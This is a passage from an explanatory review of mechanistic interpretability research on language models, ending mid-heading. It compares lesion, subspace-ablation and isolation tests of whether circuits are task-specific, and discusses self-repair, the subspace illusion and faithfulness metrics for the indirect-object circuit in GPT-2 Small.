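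The low specificity of whole parts is partly due to their size. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 24 parts. Almost all of the parts EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks, so different tasks had nearly the same circuit. The circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects were identical, so removing them could not show any specificity between those two tasks.

This doesn't explain the whole result, because the Llama and Qwen circuits overlapped much less and their EAP-IG gaps were still between −0.6 and 2.7 points. The RelP average is also less informative than it looks, because the two Gemma models had gaps of over 13 points while the other three had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1.

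These circuits may still contain whole parts that are specific to one task. To look for them, Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into shared parts and parts exclusive to one task, using a stricter definition that counted only parts present in every example's circuit. For most tasks, removing the shared parts did the most damage, and removing the exclusive parts harmed other tasks about as much as their own. Addition was the exception, as the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks when the parts exclusive to addition were removed.

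The low reuse of neurons can be misleading too, because reuse counts neurons without measuring their effects. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for a single example contains about 24,000 neurons, while the average task circuit, made up of neurons that recur across examples, contains only 2,242. Yet removing these recurring neurons seriously harms performance on most tasks. The neurons that don't recur may be noise from the attribution method, or they may handle details specific to one example.

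### Sparse features

Sparse features might combine the advantages of both, since autoencoders are meant to separate the features that share neurons. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma 2 2B with existing autoencoders for the residual stream after each layer. They replaced the stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction plus whatever the reconstruction missed, so the model's output stayed the same until they set a feature to zero.

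Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, far below the 91–100% for heads and MLP blocks. Most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gaps were also close, at 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits had about a tenth as many parts as neuron circuits, which makes them easier to inspect. But the test covers only one model. The missed part of the stream also stayed in place during every ablation, so information there could have kept the model working.

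The indirect-object task shows how a low-reuse circuit can mislead a researcher who tests only the shared features. Removing the 256 features that most examples shared left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features reduced the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, which divides its probability by more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

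### Four domains in larger models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion about modularity in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a network of regions in the human brain, although many of the tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner.

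For each task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then removed one task's neurons while the model performed a different task. They did this with a form of resample ablation, replacing the neurons' values with those from the corrupted version of the example the model was processing.

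Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5% when they came from different domains. The table shows the average losses by domain.

| Domain | Tasks | Own neurons removed, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons removed, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons removed, tasks in this domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
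| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

Language comes closest to a double dissociation. Removing language neurons barely affects the other domains, and language is barely affected when their neurons are removed. Han and colleagues asked a model how heat would change a rubber band. Without its top 5% of language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When they instead removed its top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote fluent sentences but got the physics wrong. The difference between social-reasoning tasks and the others was not statistically significant in either direction.

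The 25.9% average is weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks make up 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Giving each domain equal weight would reduce the average to about 19%. Some of the formal reasoning tasks are also very similar. Four of them are addition and subtraction with two or three numbers, written in digits or words, so we should expect them to share neurons.

Tasks in one domain tend to share vocabulary, which could make their neurons overlap even if the model did no specialised reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks by how similar their prompts were. The best of four text measures recovered the four domains with a score of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78.

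Han and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2 Small, which did well on the language tasks but failed almost all the reasoning tasks. Its language neurons were separate from the rest, but there was little separation among the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning. They take this to mean that the modular organisation depends on the model being able to do the tasks. The comparison makes it less likely that the prompts alone produce the four groups. However, it measures only the overlap between sets of neurons and includes no ablation, and GPT-2 Small differs from the other models in size and training as well as ability. GPT-2 Small also tended to prefer the same answer for the original and the corrupted input, so there was little successful reasoning for attribution patching to trace.

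The result supports specialisation by domain, but each of the four domains looks more like a family of overlapping sets of neurons than a single fixed component. Pairs of tasks in the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either set. For sets of equal size, this means the two tasks share about 23% of their neurons, compared with about 6% for tasks in different domains.

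### Language and arithmetic

Whether two tasks appear to share a mechanism can also depend on whether their circuits are compared by overlap or by function. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five language models. Formal tasks concern grammar and fluent wording, while functional tasks use language for other purposes, such as reasoning or recalling facts. The circuits for formal and functional tasks overlapped little, but so did the circuits for different formal tasks. They found no single language circuit comparable to the brain's language network.

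A separation did appear when they tested sufficiency, by checking whether one task's circuit could perform another task. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used the same kind of test on ten tasks and five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their circuits consist of the connections between heads and MLP blocks that score in the top 2.5% under EAP-IG. Every other connection carries its value from the corrupted input:

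faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score on corrupted input) / (score on original input − score on corrupted input)

A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the intact model, and 0 means it does no better than the model does on the corrupted input. The table shows part of the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Circuit taken from | Arithmetic in digits | Arithmetic in words | Spelling out a sum | Subject–verb agreement | Choosing "he" or "she" |
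|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Spelling out a sum | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

The two arithmetic circuits are almost interchangeable, although one task uses digits and the other uses words. Neither circuit works for either grammar task. This is good evidence that the arithmetic circuits depend on more than how the numbers are written.

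The separation is weaker in the other direction. The circuit for subject–verb agreement scores 0.24 on arithmetic, 40% of the arithmetic circuit's own score. The circuit for spelling out a sum such as "2 * 1 + 3" in words reaches 80%, even though spelling out a sum needs no calculation. These scores would be easier to interpret beside those of random circuits of the same size. When Kisako and colleagues instead kept only as many connections as each task needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.85, the spelling circuits transferred less to other tasks. Surplus connections therefore probably explain some of the apparent sharing.

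Kisako and colleagues also looked for sharing between two tasks where it seemed most likely, because sentences and sums both have a nested structure. One task was about which words belong together, and the other was about which part of a sum to calculate first. The sentence circuit scored 0.18 on sums, where the sum circuit scored 0.57, and the sum circuit scored 0.14 on sentences, where the sentence circuit scored 0.69.

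The sum task was a poor test of separation, though. All eight other circuits, including the three for grammar and word meaning, scored between 0.30 and 0.47 on it. One reason may be that scoring covered only the first token of an answer such as "2 * 5". Those three circuits did worse when the whole answer was scored.

### Why the conclusions differ

Li and Subramani warn that circuits are not a precise way to control behaviour, and Han and colleagues describe a modular architecture. The two studies' set-ups differ in at least five ways.

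| | Li and Subramani | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parts removed | Heads and MLP blocks, or neurons | Neurons |
| Share of neurons removed | About 1% in Gemma 2 2B's neuron circuits, over 70% in its circuits of heads and blocks | 0.1% |
| Comparison | A task's own circuit and those of other tasks | Tasks in the same domain and in other domains |
| Model size | 2.6 to 4 billion parameters | 24 to 123 billion parameters |
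| Main form of ablation | Zero | Value from the corrupted input |

The choice of parts explains most of the contrast. When Li and Subramani ablated neurons instead of whole parts, keeping the models, tasks and form of ablation the same, the specificity gap rose from 0.7 to 29.4 points. Their neuron results agree with those of Han and colleagues, who did not test whole heads or blocks. Neither study removed subspaces that cut across neurons, which could separate tasks differently.

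However, switching to neurons also means removing a smaller share of the network. Han and colleagues varied this share in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. As they increased it from 0.05% to 5% of neurons, the average loss rose from 15.0 to 43.0 points within a domain and from 1.2 to 16.6 points on tasks in other domains. Larger lesions were therefore less specific as measured by the ratio between the two losses, which fell from 12.9 to 2.6, but more specific as measured by the difference, which rose from 13.8 to 26.4 points.

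In Li and Subramani's models, larger neuron circuits had smaller gaps. Keeping the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10% reduced the gap from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG. Lesion size therefore matters, but its effect would be hard to separate completely from that of the type of part. Even the smallest Gemma circuits made of whole parts, which have three MLP blocks, contain 12% of the model's MLP neurons. At that size, the addition circuit was specific in most of the models.

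The breadth of the tasks affects what counts as specific. Li and Subramani's two sets of science questions come from the same benchmark, and their circuits overlap even at the level of neurons. When removing one set's circuit also lowers performance on the other set, the specificity gap shrinks. Han and colleagues would count the same drop as evidence that the neurons serve a domain. Han and colleagues' comparison is therefore easier to pass, but it can't show that a set of neurons serves one particular task. Breadth also can't explain why removing whole parts and removing neurons gave such different gaps on the same six tasks.

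Model size is a less convincing explanation. Neuron circuits were already specific in models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, and there was no steady trend among the larger ones. The ratio of same-domain to cross-domain losses was 6.1 for the 24-billion-parameter model, 12.3 for one 32-billion-parameter model and 8.5 for the 123-billion-parameter model. Li and Subramani do suggest that larger models may have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific. Testing this would require removing whole heads and blocks from larger models.

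The type of ablation affects the size of the losses much more than their pattern. Replacing a neuron's value with one from the corrupted input pushes the model towards a wrong answer, whereas using zero or an average only removes information. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating neurons for formal reasoning lowered performance on other tasks in the domain by 32.9 points with corrupted values, 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. Losses in other domains were 2.7, 0.6 and 0.7 points, so the neurons stayed specific under all three methods. However, the headline figure of 25.9% partly measures how easily the neurons can mislead the model. Li and Subramani's contrast also held under mean ablation, with EAP-IG gaps of 1.6 points for whole parts and 36.1 for neurons.

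Han and colleagues add up attribution scores over all examples of a task, so they don't report how often the same neurons matter from one example to the next. The neurons they find could vary as much between examples as Li and Subramani's and still pass the domain test.

### Networks that repair themselves

Removing a component can lead researchers to underestimate its role if other parts take over its work. McGrath and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *The Hydra Effect*. They found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated.

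Removing a component can hide its contribution if another unit compensates. Let y = h + b, where b is a backup unit equal to 2 − h when h is below 2, and zero otherwise. When h = 2, b is zero and h supplies the whole output. If h is set to zero, b rises to 2 and y doesn't change, so h appears to do nothing. Attribution patching can also miss h's contribution, since b cancels any change in h between 0 and 2. In ordinary redundancy, by contrast, both copies are active from the start.

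Self-repair mainly makes negative results less reliable. If removing a component causes a large loss, the network did not fully compensate, and the component was necessary under that ablation. Self-repair can also make a component look more specific than it is. If a unit serves two tasks and only one of them has a backup, removing the unit will harm only the other task.

Researchers can reduce the problem of self-repair by removing several parts together, including likely backups, and by checking whether later layers change their output after the lesion. Trying a different lesion before concluding that a component has no role also helps. In the indirect-object case, removing the shared features had no effect on accuracy, which could have been a sign of self-repair. But removing each example's own features had a large effect, so the simpler explanation is that the first lesion missed the features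 that select the name.

### The lesioned microprocessor

Even a perfectly specific lesion may reveal little about what a component does. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made this point in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated an old microprocessor that could run three video games, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked which games still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*, but no transistor has the job of running a particular game. Each helps with a simple operation that only one of the games may depend on.

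The same could be true of a set of neurons that passes a test of task specificity. A neuron needed only for addition might represent digits, recognise a plus sign or hold an intermediate result. Comparison with random control sets can show that the chosen neurons matter more than others, but it can't show why.

With more tasks, it is less likely that only one of them needs a given operation, so the 46 tasks of Han and colleagues are a stronger test than three games in this respect. Choosing tasks that separate the possible explanations helps even more. Kisako and colleagues did this by writing the same sums in digits and in words, and by asking models to spell out a sum without calculating it. A circuit that only recognised digits should fail on sums in words, but the arithmetic circuit did almost as well on them. The spelling circuit scored high on arithmetic, which suggests that part of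 the work is reading the sum, a step both tasks need. A component that reads the sum would look specific to arithmetic in any test without the spelling task.

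## Evidence from subspaces that cut across neurons

Most of the lesions so far removed neurons or larger parts. Such lesions can miss computations that share neurons but use separate subspaces.

### The two-unit network, rotated

The original two-unit network computed y1 = 2·x1 and y2 = 3·x2, with one hidden unit for each. Rotating its hidden layer by 45 degrees, and flipping the sign of the second unit, gives

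h1′ = (x1 + x2)/√2 and h2′ = (x1 − x2)/√2

New output weights undo the mixing:

y1 = √2·(h1′ + h2′) and y2 = (3/√2)·(h1′ − h2′)

The outputs are the same as before for every input, but the lesions now look very different. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 2:

| Removed | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 6 |
| unit h1′ | −1 | 1.5 |
| unit h2′ | 3 | 4.5 |
| direction (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 6 |
| direction (1, −1)/√2 | 2 | 0 |

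Removing either unit changes both outputs, so someone who lesioned individual units would conclude that the network has no modules. Removing a direction means subtracting the hidden state's component along it. The component of (h1′, h2′) along (1, 1)/√2 has length x1, so subtracting it removes x1 and leaves x2 unchanged. The double dissociation returns because the network still separates x1 from x2, but along directions that combine the two units.

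### Permutations, rotations and linear maps

Saha and colleagues search for such directions by learning a matrix Q. It turns a layer's activations h into new coordinates z = Qh, which they divide into three blocks: z_A for one function, z_B for another, and a residual block for everything else. To remove z_A, they set it to zero and convert back with the inverse of Q. They compare three families of Q:

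- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the space, which keeps all lengths and angles.
- An invertible matrix can stretch and skew the space as well, so the blocks no longer have to be at right angles. A penalty limits its *condition number*, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest.

Each family contains the one before it. The most restricted family that separates two functions therefore describes how they are arranged in the layer.

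A small change to the example shows why a rotation may not be enough. Let h1 = x1 and h2 = x1 + x2, with y1 = 2·h1 and y2 = 3·(h2 − h1). The outputs for x1 = 1 and x2 = 2 are still 2 and 6. The only direction whose removal always sets y1 to zero is h1, but removing it also raises y2 to 9. The skewed coordinates z1 = h1 and z2 = h2 − h1 allow each output to be removed without changing the other. Zeroing z1 gives outputs of 0 and 6, and zeroing z2 gives 2 and 0. The map from h to z has a condition number of about 2.6.

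### Training the map and scoring the lesions

For networks with explicit tasks, Saha and colleagues record hidden states during tasks A and B. They then train Q together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B, to minimise

error of f_A(z_A) on task A + error of f_B(z_B) on task B + penalty

The penalty keeps Q within its family. Training rewards each block for containing enough information to do its task, but not for the damage caused by removing it. The lesions that follow are therefore a largely separate test, though not entirely, because every 100 rounds of training the researchers estimate how well the blocks dissociate, and they keep the version with the best estimate.

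They score the lesions, on new trials, with a *double dissociation index*:

DDI = max(min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B), 0)

S_A is the accuracy that task A loses when its own block is missing, and C_A is the accuracy it loses when B's block is missing. S_B and C_B are the same for task B. The index is positive only if the smaller intended loss (S_A or S_B) exceeds the larger unintended loss (C_A or C_B), so a large intended loss on one task cannot make up for a small one on the other.

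### Results in recurrent networks

A recurrent network repeatedly updates a hidden state as its input arrives. Saha and colleagues trained 256-unit recurrent networks on 11 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments. They then tried to separate two tasks that share no obvious steps: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger.

They used two activation functions. Softplus stays near zero for negative inputs and rises for positive ones, while tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. For each unit, they compared how much its activity varied during each task:

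(variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B)

In the softplus network, 74% of units scored beyond 0.5 in either direction, which means they varied mainly with one task. In the tanh network, only 30% did. Earlier researchers had taken this kind of result to mean that tanh networks lack modular structure. The lesions suggest otherwise:

| Blocks consist of | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
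|---|---|---|
| Neurons, chosen by the score above | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions after a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A learned permutation, which searches for a better choice of neurons, reached an index of only 0.08 in the tanh network. The two tasks therefore have separable subspaces in that network but no separable sets of neurons. In the softplus network, the linear map scored slightly below the rotation it started from. Every rotation is a linear map, so a perfect search would have scored at least as high. Because the search is imperfect, small differences in the index mean little.

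A second experiment used ten tanh networks that saw noisy motion and colour together and had to judge one or the other, depending on a cue. Sets of neurons and rotations gave indices near zero for subspaces of every size from 2 to 50 dimensions. Linear maps did much better:

| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
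| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger unintended loss is 3.6, which gives an index of about 0.28. The scale ends at 1, but a network reduced to guessing still gets half the answers right and so loses only 37 points. An index of 0.28 is about three quarters of that loss.

Removing the residual also lowers performance on both tasks by about 15 points, so the motion and colour subspaces can be separated from each other but are not self-contained. Saha and colleagues conclude that the residual holds information that the tasks share, or copies of information found elsewhere. The residual makes up most of the hidden state, since each task's subspace has at most 50 dimensions.

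The same networks show that a direction can carry information without the network relying on that direction. Ordinary regression found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion well (R² = 0.77) and another that predicted the colour signal (R² = 0.76). Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

### Vision and language models

For pretrained models, Saha and colleagues replaced the tasks with pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in another. One pair of images might show the same scene in different artistic styles, and another might show different scenes in the same style. Training pulls the first pair together in a content subspace and the second pair together in a style subspace. For language, one subspace groups paraphrases and the other groups sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words.

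The experiments on pretrained models test these functions by retrieval, although the abstract says the functions dissociate "under subspace ablation". In these experiments, Saha and colleagues did not remove the content subspace to check whether the model could still recognise objects, but they suggest this test as a next step.

The image test set combines 100 new scenes with 100 new styles, so every image has 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. For Swin-Base, an image transformer, the measure is the share of an image's 99 nearest neighbours that have the right property. The table shows this share for the intended subspace divided by the share for the other subspace, so 1 means no selectivity. For Pythia 410M, a small language model, the measure is accuracy, or how often the right sentence is found first. The table shows the intended subspace's accuracy minus the other's,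 divided by the intended subspace's accuracy, so 0 means no selectivity and 1 means the other subspace never finds the right sentence first.

| Map | Swin-Base, style | Swin-Base, content | Pythia, grammar | Pythia, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Linear map | 16.08 | 5.26 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

In both models, mixing neurons makes the properties much easier to separate. In Pythia, a rotation alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The result for meaning is partly unsurprising because paraphrases often share words, whereas the sentences with matching grammar share few. Mixing neurons also helps in most of the other image models, but not in the ResNets, where even linear maps gave ratios close to 1.

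The subspaces also predict activity in different brain areas. The style subspace better predicts activity in early visual areas and the content subspace in later ones, while the meaning subspace predicts activity in the brain's language areas better than the grammar subspace does. This supports the labels on the subspaces but doesn't show that the models use the subspaces separately. As the regression directions show, information can be easy to read out of a network that doesn't use it. Until someone removes these subspaces and measures behaviour, they remain components. The evidence that language models have separable parts comes from lesions of neurons, such as those of Han and colleagues.

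### Could the search create the separation?

A linear map of a 256-dimensional state has up to 65,536 adjustable numbers. With that many, training the map might create a separation that the network does not have. Saha and colleagues tested for this in several ways.

In the motion and colour networks, learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. Shuffling is the more informative control because it repeats the whole search and removes only the link between hidden states and answers. In Swin-Base, training with shuffled content and style labels also left selectivity close to chance.

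The method also failed, as it should, to separate tasks that share their main computation. One pair of tasks asked for the same comparison with and without a delay between the stimuli, and another added a cue about which stimuli to attend to. The best index for these pairs across all settings was 0.052. Similarly, the method could separate the content of stylised digits from their style, but not from their category, which the content determines.

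These controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary set of labels would produce a dissociation. They don't rule out that the intervention acts through a route that the network doesn't normally use, even if the labels are real and the information is present.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this problem with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units are h = (x, 0, x), and the output is

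y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x

The first unit carries x but doesn't affect the output, the second could affect the output but is always zero, and the third produces the entire output.

We can run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value from x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units. The two hidden states differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds 2 to each unit. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5, as if the direction carried x to the output. But replacing the full values of both units with those from x = 5 leaves the output unchanged, because the second unit is zero on both inputs. The patch along the mixed direction changes the second unit only because the first unit differs between the inputs, and the second unit then has an effect it never has in normal operation.

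Lesions can mislead in the same way. Removing this direction when x = 1 changes the hidden state to (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output to 0, so the direction appears necessary. But setting the first two units to zero leaves the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns a subspace by patching it from one input to another and adjusting it until the output changes as intended. They looked for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, once in an MLP block that seems to play little part in the task and once in the residual stream. They scored each patch by the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that it removed. A score above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

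| Patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the block's output weights cancel. Many directions are cancelled this way, because the block has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions. If the MLP direction really carries the signal, removing its disconnected part should make no difference, but doing so removes most of the effect. For the residual-stream direction, the researchers counted as disconnected whatever three key attention heads could not read, and the effect remains after that part is removed. Similar patches can change a model's answer to a factual question at MLP blocks where patching the whole block does almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues argue that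 this helps explain why editing a weight matrix can change a fact even if the matrix doesn't store it.

The word "illusion" is open to dispute. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer of the three-unit network can swap the roles of the misleading direction and the real one. They also offer another description, in which the MLP block holds two signals that normally cancel and the patch moves only one. They consider this unlikely because it would have to be true of almost any MLP block between two parts that communicate. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that Wu and colleagues reject the idle-route interpretation.

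Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a check that does not depend on settling this. If a state is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction raises the output by 4, and the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. By the same reasoning, the rest of GPT-2's MLP block should contribute about −55%.

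They find that such excesses are common and come largely from the training objective, which in DAS usually rewards larger effects without limit. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way just before the output changed the model's classification of film reviews three times as much as replacing the whole input did. Across 14 models, training directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input removed most of the excess. Even the successful residual-stream direction of Makelov and colleagues (140.7% against 123.6%) may therefore get some of its strength from its training objective.

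This problem is probably less serious for the recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues. Their training doesn't reward the effect of an intervention, except in the choice of which version to keep. Everything a recurrent network remembers also passes through its hidden state, as everything at one token position passes through the residual stream, so information can't bypass the lesion. But a lesion could still push the hidden state outside its normal range.

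### Maps without restrictions

The risk is greater if the map can be nonlinear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm for the task the network solves. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that some hidden state can produce each possible output. A complex enough map can then identify the input from any hidden state and match each answer the algorithm would give to a hidden state that produces it. The map itself carries out the algorithm's computation, so the alignment reveals nothing about how the network is organised.

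Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. They trained invertible neural networks as maps between Pythia models and a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task. With an eight-layer map, interventions on the 410-million-parameter model matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Requiring a map to be invertible therefore does not by itself prevent it from matching a model to an algorithm the model has not learned.

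### What linearity and new data can rule out

A linear map cannot store such a lookup table. When Sutter and colleagues used such a map on the same model, alignment roughly followed the model's accuracy as it learned the task. Alignment sometimes exceeded that accuracy, however, so even a linear map may do part of the task itself. Limiting the map's condition number helps by restricting how much it can magnify small differences. In practice, the limit can be loose. Some of the maps Saha and colleagues learned for Swin-Base had condition numbers of around 10,000, though they also found good separation at much lower values.

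A linear map could miss real modules that use nonlinear representations. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there was no known case of a pretrained language model using a nonlinear representation for a variable in its computation, but researchers had found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks. A low index for a linear map is therefore weaker evidence against modularity than a high index is for it.

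Testing on new data catches maps that have memorised their training examples. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps worked on new sentences but failed when the test sentences used entirely different names. But the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 passed a test with new names, objects, places and sentence templates. It relies on a regular feature of the network's geometry, so it generalises as well as a real one would. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. Only the comparison with the whole block, or with the direction with its disconnected part removed, reveals the problem.

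Saha and colleagues tested their recurrent networks only on new trials of the same tasks, so, as with the microprocessor lesions, the function of the part being studied remains uncertain. The motion subspace might represent motion or only the left-or-right decision based on it. Testing the networks on a third task that required the motion signal for a different decision could help distinguish these possibilities.

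## Evidence from running a component alone

To test whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers keep the component, ablate the rest of the network, and check whether the behaviour survives. This is the opposite of a lesion test, which removes only the component, and it can correct a mistaken conclusion drawn from one. For example, removing a component that only reads the digits of a sum would stop the network from adding, which could suggest that the component does the addition, but it could not add if it ran alone.

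An isolation test has four steps:

1. Choose a component and the behaviour it is supposed to produce.
2. Choose replacement values for every other part of the network.
3. Run the network on examples of the behaviour, with the replacement values everywhere outside the component.
4. Compare its score with that of the intact network.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied this test to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. In one example, the sentence mentions Mary and John and stops after "John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". They measured how much higher the model's raw score (*logit*) was for the right name than for the other name. This difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name.

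Working backwards from the output, they found 26 attention heads, out of the model's 144, that seemed to do most of the work. The main ones fall into three groups:

- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
- S-inhibition heads use this information to make later heads pay less attention to "John" (S stands for subject).
- Name mover heads copy the name that still gets attention, "Mary", to the output.

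The circuit also includes heads that find the repeated name in another way, and negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with an average. The circuit is faithful if its average logit difference, F(C), is close to the whole model's, F(M). The gap, |F(M) − F(C)|, was 0.46, and the circuit achieved 87% of the model's average logit difference.

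### What the rest of the network still supplies

Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks working normally when they tested the 26 heads, so the heads did not run alone. Removing any one block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. The heads are therefore sufficient only together with the MLP blocks.

The averages also supply information about the sentence's grammar, because they come from sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names. Wang and colleagues avoided averaging over the original sentences because that would also have preserved the fact that one name appears twice, which the circuit is supposed to detect itself.

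A small example shows how much these choices can matter. Let y = a·b, where a is 1 if the text calls for a name and 0 otherwise, and b is +1 or −1 depending on which name is right. Suppose 10% of all text calls for a name, and we keep only b:

| Replacement for a | y when b = 1 | Share of the intact output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0% |
| Average over all text | 0.1 | 10% |
| Average over sentences that call for a name | 1 | 100% |

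With the last replacement, b only has to choose between the names. With zero as the replacement, it would also have to establish that a name is needed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* shows that the task a real circuit has to perform also depends on the ablation, and concludes that faithfulness scores reflect researchers' choices as well as the circuit. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same procedure, and they don't show what would happen under replacements chosen to do the most damage.

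### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either of them does. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the explanation. They therefore add two criteria:

- *Completeness*: the circuit and the model should stay similar when they lose the same parts. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
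- *Minimality*: every part should matter in some situation. For each part v, there should be a set K such that removing v from the circuit makes a large difference once K is gone.

In the example, C₁ fails the completeness test when K is the whole of C₁, because removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, while the model still succeeds by using C₂. The two circuits together are complete and minimal. They are minimal since removing a part of C₁ destroys the behaviour once C₂ is gone, even though it has no effect while C₂ is working.

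GPT-2 Small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit. This self-repair can make a lesion misleading, so testing for completeness requires removing parts in combination.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. When they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads from both the circuit and the model, the two scores stayed close. But when they chose the heads to remove one at a time, to make the gap between the scores as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's score. The circuit failed this test, which was the hardest test of completeness. It passed the test of minimality, but the threshold was low, since some heads changed the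 score by only about 1% of its original value.

Judged by faithfulness alone, the worse explanation would have ranked higher. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the model's score, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. One likely reason is that leaving out the negative heads raises the score, which offsets the effect of other missing parts. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, though both circuits did about equally badly in the targeted search.

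Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict how the intact model would fail. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. The model preferred the wrong name 0.7% of the time on the original prompts, 23% when an added sentence mentioned "Mary" again, and 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned "John" instead. This supports the idea that the model relies on detecting duplicates, and the evidence does not depend on a choice of ablation. It does not show that the 26 heads do all of the detecting.

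### Comparing a circuit with chance

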